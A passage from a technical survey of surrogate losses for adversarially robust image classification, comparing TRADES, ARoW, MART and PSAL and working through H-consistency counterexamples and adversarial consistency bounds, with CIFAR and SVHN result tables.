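- A projected-gradient attack on the clean input x finds an altered input x̂, which takes the place of z(x).
- Cross-entropy with label smoothing replaces the natural error. Smoothing moves a small part of the target probability from the true class to all classes equally, which is meant to make the model's probabilities more accurate.
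- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and altered predictions, multiplied by a weight β, replaces the indicator of a change in class.
- The factor 2(1 − p(y|x̂)) replaces the condition that the true class has a probability below 1/2. This factor is at least 1 whenever the condition holds and is never negative.

The loss for one example is then

CE_smooth( p(·|x), y ) + 2β·(1 − p(y|x̂))·KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x̂) ).

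The result is no longer a bound on the robust error, because the divergence is not an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. The double count also returns in a weaker form. In a two-class problem, suppose an attack lowers the probability of the true label from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes a correct prediction wrong. The factor is 1.2. If the probability instead rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the clean prediction was wrong and the factor is 0.8, but the divergence is the same. The exact bound would count the first case once and the second not at all, whereas the loss weights the first only 1.5 times as much as the second.

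The factor has a larger effect on inputs that are already safe. The CIFAR-10 experiments used β = 6 for TRADES and β = 3 for ARoW, so the multiplier on the divergence was 6 for TRADES and 6·(1 − p(y|x̂)) for ARoW. If an input's true class keeps a probability of 0.95 under attack, ARoW's multiplier is only 0.3. With these settings, ARoW never regularises an example more heavily than TRADES does.

### MART weights the same penalty differently

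*The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2023) also criticises TRADES for matching the clean and altered predictions when the clean one is wrong. Its method instead matches the prediction on the altered input to the prediction on an input changed to make the true class more likely. With a small network on CIFAR-10, this method had a natural accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 82.5% for TRADES, but accuracy under strong attack was almost the same, at 49.1% and 48.9%. The method differs from TRADES in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of misclassified inputs.

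Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, then selected the 13% of training images it misclassified and an equally large set it classified correctly. When they retrained the network, leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced robustness, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed had little effect. Adding a divergence penalty on either set improved robustness, but more so on the misclassified images. These images are probably also harder in general, so the difference may not be due to misclassification itself.

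Their method, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), therefore concentrates the penalty on misclassified inputs. The three losses compare as follows:

| Method | Loss against the true label | Factor on β·KL( p(·\|x) ‖ p(·\|x̂) ) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Cross-entropy at the clean input | 1 |
| ARoW | Smoothed cross-entropy at the clean input | 2(1 − p(y\|x̂)) |
| MART | Cross-entropy plus a margin term, at the altered input | 1 − p(y\|x) |

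MART's factor is largest for the inputs that J counts twice. This is less contradictory than it seems because MART also trains the altered input directly towards the true label, so the loss is still high when the clean and altered predictions agree on a wrong class.

In 0-1 form, MART minimises

R_rob(f) + Pr[ F(X) ≠ Y and F(X̂) ≠ F(X) ],

where X̂ is an altered input that f misclassifies, if one exists. With two classes the added term is zero, because two wrong predictions for the same input must be the same label. The target is then exactly the robust error. If X̂ were instead chosen to disagree with the clean prediction, the same expression would equal J. The choice of attack thus determines whether this objective has the flaw.

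Yang, Kong and Kim also tried the opposite of MART's weighting, a factor of 2p(y|x), which shrinks the penalty when the clean prediction is wrong. They justify it with another upper bound on the robust error, which holds for two classes but can fail for three. With three classes, a correct prediction can have a probability of 0.4. If an attack can change that prediction, the robust error is 1 but the bound is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The method still did better than MART on CIFAR-10. Its natural accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 83.2% for MART, and its accuracy against the most damaging of four separate attacks was 54.8%, compared with 51.3%.

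### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main ARoW experiments used a large network, WideResNet-34-10, with ε = 8/255 and ten attack steps during training. The figures are averages over three runs. Each method was tested with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 natural | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
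|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% | 62.20% | 32.27% | 28.66% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% | 62.23% | 33.45% | 29.07% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% | 59.76% | 33.37% | 29.68% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% | 62.38% | 34.74% | 30.42% |

On CIFAR-10, ARoW improves on TRADES by 1.8 points in natural accuracy and 0.8 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 the gains are 0.2 and 1.4 points. Yang, Kong and Kim kept the version of each method's network that was most robust on the test images, so all the accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

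MART's results depend heavily on the attack. Wang and colleagues reported 58.6% accuracy for MART and 56.4% for TRADES under PGD, using the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. In the table, MART leads TRADES by less under PGD and trails it by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. Yang, Kong and Kim attribute the drop to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack without making the network more robust. On CIFAR-100, however, MART remains slightly ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack.

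Some of ARoW's lead over TRADES comes from other parts of the training setup. When both methods use label smoothing, ARoW's lead under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.84 to 0.49 points. All the methods in the table also average the network's weights over the later part of training. Without this averaging, TRADES scores slightly higher than ARoW under AutoAttack (53.16% against 52.95%), though ARoW still leads by 2.1 points in natural accuracy. The gain in natural accuracy is therefore better established than the gain in robustness.

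TRADES and ARoW are easier to compare at equal natural or robust accuracy than at single settings. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller ResNet-18, TRADES has a natural accuracy of 82.4% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.6%. With β = 2.5, ARoW matches TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy and has a natural accuracy of 85.3%. With β = 5, ARoW matches TRADES's natural accuracy and has an AutoAttack accuracy of 51.3%.

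ARoW improves on TRADES most for the least robust images, as expected from its design. Yang, Kong and Kim grouped the CIFAR-10 test images by how well a network with standard adversarial training resisted attacks on them. In the least robust group, ARoW classified 357 images correctly under attack and TRADES 317. In the most robust group, the numbers were 3,529 and 3,524. This supports giving more weight to vulnerable inputs, but it doesn't test the double count separately, because the groups mix misclassified inputs with correctly classified ones near the decision boundary.

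Label-dependent penalties also work with unlabelled data. Wang and colleagues combined MART with pseudo-labels for 500,000 extra images and reached 65.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 63.1% for the method of Carmon and colleagues. With extra images from the same collection, ARoW reached 60.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 91.6% natural accuracy. A TRADES model with the same activation function and weight averaging reached 60.6% and 90.5%.

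## The proof that the TRADES loss is not H-consistent in general

Like the double count, a limit on the size of a model's scores can make the TRADES loss favour a less robust classifier, even when the model labels every clean input correctly. Theorems about all measurable functions do not cover this problem because those functions have no such limit, but H-consistency bounds are meant for models that have one.

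### H-consistency bounds

Let H be the set of score functions that a training method can choose from, for example all networks of one architecture with bounded weights. For a loss ℓ, write R_ℓ(h) for the average loss of h and R*_ℓ(H) for its lowest value within H. An H-consistency bound relates a surrogate loss ℓ₁ to a target loss ℓ₂ by an inequality

R_ℓ₂(h) − R*_ℓ₂(H) ≤ Γ( R_ℓ₁(h) − R*_ℓ₁(H) )

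that holds for every h in H and every distribution, where Γ is a non-decreasing function. If Γ(0) = 0 and Γ is continuous at 0, the surrogate is H-consistent, so any sequence in H that brings the surrogate risk to its minimum within H does the same for the target. The 2006 inequality is the special case in which H contains all measurable functions, the target is the 0-1 loss and Γ = ψ⁻¹.

For a restricted H, such bounds usually need a correction called the minimisability gap:

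M_ℓ(H) = R*_ℓ(H) − E [ inf over h in H of C_ℓ(h, X) ].

Here C_ℓ(h, x) is the expected loss of h at the input x, averaged over the random label. The first term requires one function for all inputs, while the second lets every input have its own best function, so the gap is never negative. The bounds then take the form

R_ℓ₂(h) − R*_ℓ₂(H) + M_ℓ₂(H) ≤ Γ( R_ℓ₁(h) − R*_ℓ₁(H) + M_ℓ₁(H) ).

If the surrogate's gap is positive, reducing its excess risk to zero may still leave some excess risk in the target. Over all measurable functions, the gap is zero for ordinary losses but not for the robust error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* gives the robust error's gap in this case as R*_rob − R*_nat, the same g that the TRADES bound can't fall below.

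This kind of bound suits neural networks better because it compares a network with the best network in H. A bound over all measurable functions instead uses the lowest surrogate risk of any function, which the network may be unable to approach however long it trains. The size of H can also change Γ. For linear functions with a bias term of at most B and the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(α), *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* derives Γ(u) = u/tanh(B). This is u when the bias is unlimited but 2.16u when B = 0.5, so the same excess surrogate risk gives a bound more than twice as large.

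### The theorem and its counterexample

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the TRADES loss lacks H-consistency. They analyse the binary loss

φ(y·h(x)) + max over x′ in B(x, ε) of φ( h(x)·h(x′)/λ ), with φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)).

H is the set of linear functions h(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1. Inputs lie in the unit ball, and the attacker can move them by a Euclidean distance of ε = 0.1. The theorem states that, for some distribution, a function in H has a robust error of 0 but the TRADES loss is not H-consistent for any λ > 0.

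The distribution has four points in the plane. Two are close to the origin and two are far from it:

| Point | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.109) | + | (1 − q)/2 |
| (0, 0.109) | − | (1 − q)/2 |
| (0.994, −0.109) | + | q/2 |
| (−0.994, 0.109) | − | q/2 |

The proof has four steps.

1. Since ‖w‖ = 1, the attacker can lower any margin y·(w·x) by exactly 0.1. A point is therefore safe if its margin exceeds 0.1. The vector w = (0, −1), which points straight down, gives all four points a margin of 0.109, so its robust error is 0.
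2. The smallest product h(x)·h(x′) in the ball is m² − 0.1|m|, where m is the margin at x. The TRADES loss at a point is therefore φ(m) + φ((m² − 0.1|m|)/λ), which depends only on m.
3. No margin can exceed 1, and this loss is lowest at m = 1. The far points reach that margin when w points directly at the far positive point, about 6° below the horizontal. As q tends to 1, the minimiser of the TRADES risk tends to this direction.
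4. In that direction the near points have a margin of only 0.109² ≈ 0.012, so the attacker can flip both. The TRADES risk is at its minimum, but the robust error is 1 − q instead of 0.

The published proof doesn't give a value of q, but q = 0.9 works for every λ. A vector with a robust error of 0 must point steeply downwards, which limits its margin at the far points to 0.496. The horizontal vector w = (1, 0) has a margin of 0.994 there, so its loss is lower by at least 0.16 at the far points. At the near points its loss is higher by at most 0.75. Since 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144 is more than 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, no vector with a robust error of 0 minimises the TRADES risk, and the minimiser has a robust error of 10%.

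A second theorem covers a case in which no function in H has zero robust error. Inputs are uniform on the unit circle. The label is always + on the right half and always − on the lower left quarter, and on the upper left quarter both labels are equally likely. Because the inputs are spread evenly, rotating w doesn't change the average TRADES penalty, so the clean logistic loss alone determines the direction, whatever the value of λ. Awasthi and colleagues show that the minimiser of this loss isn't the most robust direction. Solving their equation puts the minimiser at an angle t above the horizontal with tan t = 1/3, or 18.4°, where the robust error is 20.8%. The most robust angle is 5.7°, with a robust error of 17.3%.

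### Why the 2019 theorem still holds

The TRADES bound holds for each classifier separately, so the classifier with the lowest bound need not have the lowest error. In the example with q = 0.9 and λ = 1, the bound with the base-2 logistic loss has these values:

| Direction of w | Robust error | TRADES bound |
|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 0 | 1.98 |
| Towards the far positive point | 0.10 | 1.33 |

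Both bounds are valid, and the less robust classifier has the lower one. The straight-down vector has the higher bound because its scores are small. Double counting does not contribute to the difference, since both classifiers label all four clean points correctly.

If the 2019 theorem gave a bound of 0.05 on R_rob(f) − R*_nat, that would be a guarantee about the robust error of the classifier f, so Awasthi and colleagues go too far when they write that the theorem gives no guarantee about the robust error itself. However, the theorem does not guarantee anything about the result of minimising the bound within H.

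### What "in general" leaves open

H-consistency is a claim about every distribution, so one counterexample refutes it, though the loss may still work on other distributions. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that no continuous function of the margin is H-consistent for linear functions of norm 1. Step 2 above shows that the TRADES loss is a continuous function of the margin, so it is not H-consistent for this set. The 2023 paper adds that TRADES can fail even when a perfectly robust function is available.

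Standard adversarial training has a similar problem. If H contains the zero function and can robustly give at least one input either label, then for the worst-case version of any convex loss, Γ has to be at least 1/2 everywhere, even at zero. An H-consistency bound for such a loss is therefore almost useless. (Whether the adversarial surrogate risk is consistent over all measurable functions is a separate question.)

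The proofs for both counterexamples cover every positive λ, so changing λ doesn't make the TRADES loss H-consistent in either case. Awasthi and colleagues add that essentially the same proofs work if 1/λ multiplies the penalty, as it does in the multi-class loss.

The restriction to ‖w‖ = 1 matters much more. If w can have any length, the first counterexample disappears. With w = (0, −100), every point has a margin of 10.9 and a smallest product of 9.8, so at λ = 1 the TRADES loss is only about 0.00007. Longer vectors bring it as close to zero as desired. Every robust error costs at least ln 2, either in the clean loss or in the penalty, and therefore

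R_rob(h) ≤ R_TRADES(h)/ln 2.

Any sequence that brings the TRADES risk to zero therefore brings the robust error to zero. This argument applies to any distribution and any H in which the TRADES risk can approach zero. If nothing limits the weights, a network that labels every ball correctly, with no score of zero, can bring its TRADES risk toward zero by scaling up its last layer. Real networks fall between having fixed and unlimited score sizes, since weight decay discourages large scores without fixing their size. The theorem therefore doesn't show that TRADES selects the wrong network on image data.

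### Principled smooth adversarial losses

Awasthi and colleagues propose a replacement that starts from the adversarial surrogate loss. Let φ be a non-increasing loss that changes by at most μ when the margin changes by 1. Then

max over x′ of φ(y·h(x′)) ≤ φ(y·h(x)) + ν·( y·h(x) − min over x′ of y·h(x′) )

for every ν ≥ μ, with x′ ranging over B(x, ε). The right side is the smooth adversarial loss, and PSAL (principled smooth adversarial loss) is the training method that minimises it. Unlike the TRADES penalty, its binary penalty uses the true label and counts only changes that make the prediction worse.

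With c classes, let Δ(x) list the amounts by which the true class's score exceeds each of the other c − 1 scores. The loss becomes

Σ_k φ(Δ_k(x)) + ν·max over x′ of ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖₂.

This version counts a rise in the true class's lead as much as a fall.

The guarantee comes in two parts. The first concerns the worst-case version of the sum Σ_k φ(Δ_k), where φ is 1 for negative arguments and falls to 0 at some ρ > 0. Write R_adv for its risk. Then

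R_rob(h) − R*_rob(H) + M_rob(H) ≤ R_adv(h) − R*_adv(H) + M_adv(H).

This is a true H-consistency bound up to the gaps, and it holds under two conditions. H must be symmetric across classes, and for every input x, some function in H must rank the classes in the same order throughout the ball around x, with any two scores at least ρ apart. Neural networks satisfy both conditions for a small enough ρ. The proof considers one input at a time and shows that ranking the classes wrongly, or letting the attacker change the top class, adds at least as much to the surrogate loss as to the robust error.

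This first loss is hard to train because it is flat for badly misclassified inputs. The second part therefore replaces it with the larger PSAL loss:

R_rob(h) − R*_rob(H) + M_rob(H) ≤ R_PSAL(h) − R*_adv(H) + M_adv(H).

The right side now subtracts the lowest risk of a different loss. If no function in H brings R_PSAL down to R*_adv, the right side stays positive even at the minimum of the PSAL risk. This upper bound therefore has the same weakness as the TRADES bound, and it doesn't imply that minimising the PSAL loss minimises the robust error. It does imply this if the gaps vanish and the PSAL risk can approach zero, but TRADES is also consistent when its own risk can approach zero.

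Awasthi and colleagues argue that realisability, meaning that some function in H has zero robust error, is plausible for images. They point out that networks can reach 100% robust accuracy when trained on the training and test sets together, but this shows only that a network can fit those particular images.

### How PSAL passes the two tests

Awasthi and colleagues show that the PSAL loss leads to the most robust direction on both counterexamples, but this depends on choosing ρ to fit the example. For linear functions of norm 1, the attacker always lowers the margin by exactly ε, so the PSAL penalty is the constant νε and has no effect on training. This leaves ordinary training on clean inputs with the ρ-margin loss, which is zero once the margin reaches ρ.

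For the four points, the proof sets ρ = 0.109, which equals the margin of the near points under the most robust vector. With this ρ, only that vector has a clean loss of zero. On the circle, the minimiser has sin t = ρ/3, so ρ = 0.3 gives the desired sin t = 0.1.

With ρ = 1, PSAL fails both tests. On the circle, its minimiser is the angle with tan t = 1/3, the same as for TRADES. On the four points with q = 0.9, its minimiser is a direction about 7° below the horizontal, which has a robust error of 10%. With the logistic loss and ρ = 1, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the minimiser also isn't robust in either example.

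The comparison is therefore uneven, since TRADES has to fail for every λ but PSAL has to succeed for only one ρ, chosen with knowledge of the distribution. Simulations in the 2021 paper had already suggested that the choice of ρ matters. On one distribution where zero robust error was possible, a common ramp-shaped loss led to an error of 7.8%, while a ρ-margin loss with a suitable ρ reached zero.

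### The extension to cross-entropy

The sum over classes in PSAL isn't the usual loss for neural networks. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, extend the construction to "comp-sum" losses, a family that includes cross-entropy. Let S = Σ_k e^(−Δ_k(x)). The loss is Φ_τ(S), where

Φ_τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ) for τ ≠ 1, and Φ₁(u) = ln(1 + u).

Setting τ = 1 gives cross-entropy, τ = 0 gives the sum of exponentials, and τ = 2 gives one minus the probability of the true class. The smooth adversarial version divides the scores in this loss by ρ and adds the same penalty as multi-class PSAL.

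Its guarantee also has the same structure, apart from a constant factor. Mao and colleagues multiply the surrogate side by Φ_τ(1), but they should divide by it. For example, suppose there are two classes with deterministic labels, τ = 1, and a classifier is confidently wrong everywhere. Its excess robust error is 1. The excess of the worst-case ρ-margin version of the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and multiplying by Φ₁(1) = ln 2 gives 0.48, which is too small to be an upper bound. Dividing gives exactly 1. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion, and the final bound still subtracts the minimum of a different loss.

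*H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) extends the idea to predicting numbers. It bounds the difference between a model's error under attack and the lowest clean error in H, the same kind of comparison as in the TRADES theorem.

### Experiments against TRADES

Both groups tested their losses on WideResNets (WRN) with ε = 8/255 and no extra data, and compared them with a carefully tuned version of TRADES that Gowal and colleagues published in 2020. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

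| Dataset and network | TRADES | PSAL | Smooth comp-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 / 57.90 / 57.05 | 86.63 / 59.01 / 57.46 | 86.16 / 59.35 / 57.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 / 57.54 / 56.70 | 86.71 / 58.68 / 57.13 | 85.59 / 58.92 / 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 / 55.92 / 55.19 | 86.07 / 57.12 / 55.66 | 84.50 / 57.28 / 55.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 / 31.39 / 29.93 | 62.25 / 34.11 / 30.63 | 63.10 / 33.76 / 31.05 |
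| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 / 61.01 / 57.84 | 94.31 / 63.12 / 58.08 | 93.98 / 62.97 / 58.13 |

The new losses beat TRADES on every measure in every row. PSAL gains 1.3 to 1.7 points in clean accuracy but only 0.2 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack. The comp-sum loss gains 0.2 to 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 to 1.1 points under AutoAttack. Under PGD the gains are 1.1 to 2.7 points, so much of the apparent gain in robustness disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. On SVHN, the gains under AutoAttack are about as large as the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.19 points).

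Part of PSAL's advantage may come from longer training. Awasthi and colleagues trained PSAL for 800 epochs (passes through the training data), while Mao and colleagues trained for 400, which they say follows Gowal and colleagues exactly. Both papers report the same TRADES figures, so PSAL's baseline probably trained for half as long as PSAL did. The comp-sum comparison is fairer in this respect.

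### Whether consistency explains the gains

The trained losses don't meet the conditions of their own guarantees. With c classes, the derivation of the smooth penalty needs ν ≥ √(c − 1)/ρ, even though the statement of the PSAL guarantee omits the square root. The experiments used much smaller weights:

| Experiment | ρ | ν needed | ν used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAL and comp-sum, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 1 | 3 | 1 |
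| PSAL, CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 33.2 | 6 |
| Comp-sum, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 9.9 | 1 |

Awasthi and colleagues also squared the norm in the penalty. They justify this by an equivalence for losses that are convex in h, but the equivalence changes ν, so the inequality behind the guarantee may no longer hold. Suppose there are ten classes, the true class leads each of the other nine by 0.3, and an attack removes that lead. The worst-case loss in the guarantee is then 9. PSAL's training loss is 7.2 for the clean input plus 0.81 for the penalty, or about 8.0, so it is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

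A simpler explanation is that the new penalty works better. Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4 for the results in the table but report similar results for τ = 1. With τ = 1 and ρ = 1, the clean loss is ordinary cross-entropy, as in TRADES, so the penalty is the main remaining difference. TRADES compares the predicted probabilities for the clean and altered inputs, while the new losses compare the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. When a network is very confident, a large change in scores may barely change the probabilities, so the two penalties treat such inputs differently.

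Neither paper tests whether this explanation or consistency accounts for the gains. One test would keep the penalty on scores and vary ν from below the required value to above it. If consistency were responsible, the gains should grow once ν passed that value. The published results show gains with ν at a tenth to a third of the required value, where the consistency guarantee doesn't apply.

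## Bounds that do target the adversarial Bayes error

Standard adversarial training minimises the adversarial surrogate risk R_φ^ε, and for this objective there are theorems of the kind that TRADES lacks. They limit R_rob(f) − R*_rob, the distance to the adversarial Bayes error, in terms of the excess

D(f) = R_φ^ε(f) − inf R_φ^ε,

where the infimum is over all measurable functions. Both quantities can reach zero, so nothing like the gap g is left over. The price is that the theorems need either a non-convex loss, a condition on the distribution or an adjustment after training.

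### Which losses are adversarially consistent

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) found in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error when the models are linear. A later correction to the paper notes that calibration does not always imply consistency in the adversarial setting. Meunier and colleagues ruled out convex losses over all measurable functions and conjectured that certain shifted, non-convex losses are consistent.

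Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture and settled the general question. Recall that H(η) is the lowest expected loss at an input whose label is +1 with probability η. A continuous, non-increasing, non-negative loss that tends to 0 is adversarially consistent if and only if

H(1/2) < φ(0).

So when both labels are equally likely, a score of zero must have a higher average loss than the best score. Convex losses fail this condition because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). The ρ-margin loss meets it, since a score of ρ has a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other, which gives H(1/2) = 1/2 against φ(0) = 1. The shifted sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) also meets it for any τ > 0. At τ = 1, φ(0) is 0.73 and H(1/2) is 0.5. Without the shift both values are 0.5, so a non-convex loss can also fail.

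The condition requires the best score to be at least a fixed distance from zero, whatever the label probability. Scores near zero are a problem because an attacker can change their sign while hardly changing the loss.

### Two classes on one ball

For example, let the two classes be equally common, and let both be uniform on the ball of radius ε around the origin. The label is then independent of the input, so the lowest possible error is 1/2, with or without an attacker, and any constant prediction achieves it. Let f_n be −1/n at the origin and 1/n everywhere else.

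The origin is within ε of every input, so the attacker can always reach both a negative and a positive score, and the robust error of f_n is 1 for every n. The worst loss in the ball is φ(−1/n) for either label, so the adversarial surrogate risk tends to φ(0), which is the lowest possible risk when the loss is convex. With the hinge loss, for example, the risk is 1 + 1/n and its minimum is 1, yet the robust error stays at twice its minimum. The natural error of f_n is only 1/2 because the origin has probability zero, so the other 1/2 of the robust error comes entirely from the score at that single point.

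It helps to look at thresholds other than zero. For the hinge loss and scores between −1 and 1,

R_φ^ε(f) = ∫ R_rob(f − t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

Each term is the robust error of the classifier that predicts +1 where f exceeds t. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove a weighted version for convex losses with a continuous derivative. A nearly minimal risk therefore means that most thresholds give a nearly optimal classifier, but the threshold used, t = 0, may be an exception. For f_n, every threshold below −1/n gives a classifier that always predicts +1, and every threshold above 1/n gives one that always predicts −1. Only thresholds between −1/n and 1/n give a robust error of 1.

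As t rises, the region labelled +1 can only shrink, so the region at t = 0 lies between the regions for slightly negative and slightly positive thresholds. If those two regions give essentially the same optimal classifier, the classifier at t = 0 is also optimal.

Frank shows that if the inputs have a density, a calibrated loss with H(1/2) = φ(0) is adversarially consistent for their distribution exactly when all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy. Two such classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region between their intersection and their union also gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. On the single ball, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, but most classifiers between them are not, so the condition fails. Frank regards such distributions as atypical.

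### Moving the threshold instead of changing the loss

Li and Telgarsky argue that convex losses are suitable for adversarial training if the threshold is chosen after training. For the hinge loss, this follows from the integral above. Its lowest adversarial risk is 2R*_rob, so the excess robust error, averaged over thresholds between −1 and 1, is at most D(f)/2. At least one threshold must do as well as the average, which gives

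inf over t of R_rob(f − t) − R*_rob ≤ D(f)/2.

For the logistic loss with the natural logarithm, their theorem gives a bound of about 1.22·√D(f). If the excess surrogate risk is 0.02, some threshold is guaranteed to come within 1 percentage point of the optimum for the hinge loss and within 17 points for the logistic loss. Both results hold for every distribution, including the single ball, where any threshold more than 1/n from zero fixes f_n. In practice, one would have to choose the threshold by measuring robust error on held-out data with a strong attack.

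### The same functions under the TRADES objective

The theorem against convex losses concerns R_φ^ε and doesn't automatically apply to the TRADES objective. In the single-ball example with the hinge loss and λ ≤ 1, f_n has an average clean loss of 1. Its smallest product of scores is −1/n², so the penalty is 1 + 1/(λn²) and the total tends to 2. A constant score of 1 also has a clean loss of 1, but its penalty is 0, so its total is 1, which is the minimum. The totals for f_n don't approach it. For λ > 1, the constant score has a total of 2 − 1/λ, which is still below 2.

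The difference comes from the penalty, which is at least φ(0) for any input with a score of zero, even if the score is constant throughout the ball, so it pushes scores away from zero.

With the base-2 logistic loss, whether that push is strong enough depends on λ. A constant score s costs

½(φ(s) + φ(−s)) + φ(s²/λ).

At λ = 1, a score of 1.5 gives a total loss of 1.52, again below the limit of 2 for f_n. But for small s, the clean loss rises in proportion to s²/8 while the penalty falls in proportion to s²/(2λ). If λ is 4 or more, the rise is at least as large as the fall, and checking larger scores shows that none gives a lower total than a score of zero. Non-constant functions can't do better, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged, which makes the penalty at X at least φ(f(X)²/λ). So when λ is 4 or more, the lowest possible total is 2, f_n approaches it, and the counterexample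 works against TRADES too. This calculation follows from the definitions and isn't a published result.

The hinge loss doesn't make TRADES consistent either. On the earlier distribution with four points in a row, the adversarial hinge risk is lowest for ++−−, the adversarial Bayes classifier. But the TRADES objective at λ = 0.04 is lowest for scores of 1 at A and C and 0.2 at B and D, which are all positive and so give a constant prediction. Moving the threshold doesn't help here, since every threshold gives either a constant prediction or +−+−, which has a robust error of 1.

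### Frank's linear bounds

Consistency only concerns the limit. To bound the error at a given D(f), Frank uses a minimax theorem that again allows analysis one input at a time. Suppose the attacker moves first, shifting every input by at most ε, and the classifier then minimises its error on the shifted data. The highest Bayes error the attacker can force this way equals R*_rob. The same holds for the surrogate risk, and any attack that is optimal for the surrogate is also optimal for the error.

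After such an attack, an input at x has label +1 with probability η*(x). Over the attacked data, R*_rob is the average of min{η*, 1 − η*} and inf R_φ^ε is the average of H(η*). In the first example of two neighbouring inputs, merging them is an optimal attack and gives η* = 0.6. Uniqueness up to degeneracy holds exactly when some optimal attack leaves no probability on inputs with η* = 1/2.

The linear bound assumes that η* stays at least κ away from 1/2 on almost all of the attacked data, for some κ between 0 and 1/2 with H(1/2 − κ) < φ(0). Then

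R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ (3 + √5)/2 · D(f) / ( φ(0) − H(1/2 − κ) ).

The leading constant is about 2.62. If κ = 1/4, the full multiplier of D(f) is 5.2 for the hinge loss, 13.9 for the base-2 logistic loss and 19.5 for the exponential loss. For the exponential loss with κ = 0.4, the multiplier is 6.5, compared with 2.5 for the corresponding bound without an attacker. D(f) = 0.02 therefore allows an excess robust error of 0.13 instead of 0.05.

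The noise condition has to hold for the data after the attack. For example, if two neighbouring inputs are equally common and each has a certain label, opposite to the other's, the clean data have no noise. But an optimal attack moves both inputs to the same point, where η* = 1/2. It is an open question which conditions on the clean data are sufficient, except when R*_rob = 0.

For adversarially consistent losses κ can be 0, so the bound holds for every distribution. With the ρ-margin loss it gives a multiplier of 5.2, but the earlier proof by Frank and Niles-Weed gives 1. The ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so R_rob(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f). Since its H(η) is min{η, 1 − η}, its lowest adversarial risk is R*_rob, and subtracting R*_rob from both sides gives the bound with multiplier 1. For this loss, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* also has H-consistency bounds for linear functions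 and networks with one hidden layer.

If R*_rob = 0, a second theorem gives

R_rob(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f)/φ(0).

When φ(0) = 1, this is the earlier fact that the adversarial surrogate risk bounds the robust error from above. The theorem applies to classes more than 2ε apart.

### Why the linear bound holds

When the optimal attack moves a clean input x with label +1 to x′, the excess robust error has two parts. The first is the shortfall, which is 1 if f makes a mistake somewhere in the ball around x but not at x′, and the second is the excess conditional error at x′. The excess surrogate risk splits in the same way. Its first part is the worst loss in the ball minus the loss at x′, and its second is the excess conditional surrogate risk at x′. The argument for label −1 is symmetric.

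Let Δ = φ(0) − H(1/2 − κ) and t = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.38, and choose β > 0 so that φ(β) = φ(0) − tΔ. There are three cases:

- **No shortfall.** Only the conditional error at x′ remains. The ordinary bound under the noise condition limits it to 1/Δ times the excess conditional surrogate risk.
- **A shortfall, with f(x′) ≥ β.** The worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0), and the loss at x′ is at most φ(β). They differ by at least tΔ, so the shortfall of 1 is at most 1/(tΔ) times this difference.
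- **A shortfall, with f(x′) between 0 and β.** The two losses may now be almost equal, as they are for f_n. But a score this close to zero costs at least φ(β) for either label, while the best score at x′ costs at most H(1/2 − κ). The excess conditional surrogate risk is therefore at least (1 − t)Δ. It has to cover both the shortfall and the conditional error, which requires a multiplier of (1 + 1/(1 − t))/Δ.

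For the chosen t, 1/t and 1 + 1/(1 − t) both equal (3 + √5)/2. The noise condition matters in the last case because, with a convex loss and κ = 0, Δ is zero and a score near zero may have no excess loss.

### The general bound and a Gaussian example

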